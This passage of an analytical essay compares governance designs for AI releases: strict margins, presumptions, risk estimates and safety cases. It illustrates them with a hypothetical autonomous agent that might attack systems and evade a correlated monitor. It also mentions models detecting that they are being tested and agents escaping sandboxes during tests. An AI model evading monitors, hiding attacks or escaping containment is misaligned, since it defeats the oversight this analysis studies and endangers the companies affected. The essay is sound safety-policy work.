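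Outside access has since grown. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give them the same access as employees. The published terms cover assessing and reporting, but a presumption would also require the power to say no. Outside reviewers can find things that developers miss. In October, METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

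Koessler and colleagues favor the design in which risk estimates "inform, but not determine" decisions. A company or regulator sets a limit on acceptable risk, uses it to help choose capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on those thresholds. If an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. The company could also keep a capability threshold that seems too lax based on its estimates, if it has good reason to distrust them or the benefits are large. This flexibility makes sense while estimates are poor, but it can loosen protections as well as tighten them, and the design makes no protection compulsory. Koessler and colleagues would rely more on estimates as they improve, which later work such as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tries to make possible.

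The remaining design uses a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough. A developer can include margins, layers and risk estimates in the argument, but no particular one is required.

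On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines rest on training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run. Managers in charge of training would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

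Individual vetoes are a real protection because one doubtful manager can stop a run. But all the managers work for the company and rely on much the same information, so their judgements can also fail together. The proposal also requires a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert about it in time, whatever the safety case concluded about the run's risk. OpenAI also recommends set thresholds that block a run if a model recognizes too often that it is being tested. Its safety cases therefore already include a few limits of the kind that a separate margin rule would impose.

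### One release under each design

Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that maintains companies' computer systems for days at a time with little supervision. The rules set a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per year for the chance that the agent carries out a serious attack. They also require stronger security for any model that scores 100 or more on a hacking test, and a model without that security must score at least 20 points lower, to leave a margin. Containment and monitoring must be independent of the model and of each other.

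The developer's analysts multiply three yearly estimates:

0.01 (the agent attempts an attack) × 0.02 (containment fails) × 0.1 (the monitor misses it) = 0.00002

That is 1 in 50,000, one-fifth of the guideline. But the model scores 88, so its margin is 12 points instead of 20, and the developer has not installed the stronger security. The monitor is a smaller model trained on mostly the same data as the agent, so the two may share blind spots. If the monitor missed half of the attacks that mattered, the risk would be 1 in 10,000, equal to the guideline. If it missed all of them, the risk would be 1 in 5,000, twice the guideline.

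Outside testers using different methods also got scores within 5 points of 88, and the developer will not update the model for three months.

| Design | The 12-point margin | The related monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict double condition | Too small | Not independent | No release until the developer installs the stronger security and a different monitor |
| Presumption | Probably acceptable for three months | Not acceptable without evidence of independence | Release after the developer replaces the monitor |
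| Estimates that inform | Below the threshold, so nothing happens automatically | One consideration among several | Probably released now |
| Safety case | Acceptable if the managers accept the argument | Acceptable if nobody objects | Released unless a manager uses a veto |

The strict rule treats both shortcomings alike, although the evidence about them is very different. The outside tests suggest that the true score is at most about 93, which leaves some room below 100 for a model that will not change. An outside reviewer can take that into account. There is no comparable evidence that the monitor would catch what the agent hides, and the low risk estimate cannot provide it because it already assumes that the monitor would.

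Under the design in which estimates inform decisions, the shared weakness might go unnoticed, because the estimate is within the guideline and so does not trigger a notice to the board or extra tests. Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate each step of a scenario, which makes it harder to steer the total toward a convenient answer. Here that precaution could make the weakness harder to notice. One assessor would judge the agent, another the containment and a third the monitor, and unless someone told them to consider how the steps were connected, none would be responsible for noticing that the monitor resembled the agent.

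The safety case gives managers a better chance of noticing the problem, because the developer has to argue in writing that its protections work together. A good reviewer would ask for evidence that the monitor is independent. But a manager under pressure to release might accept that strong containment makes up for the lack of such evidence, and no rule would stop the release.

Suppose instead that the model meets both margins, with a score of 60 and an unrelated monitor, but the analysts put the risk at an unacceptable 1 in 5,000. The strict rule and the presumption both block the release, because meeting the margins does not excuse an unacceptable estimate. Under the design in which estimates inform decisions, the case now goes to the board or the regulator, who could still allow the release if they distrusted the estimate.

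A presumption works best in the example, if the reviewer is competent and can refuse. It suits margins in test scores particularly well, because their size is so uncertain that developers should be able to challenge it with evidence. A strict rule is better for a few protections, such as stopping a test when agents get out of their sandbox. Stopping the test does little harm compared with a break-in at another company, and the staff on duty should not have to estimate the risk first.
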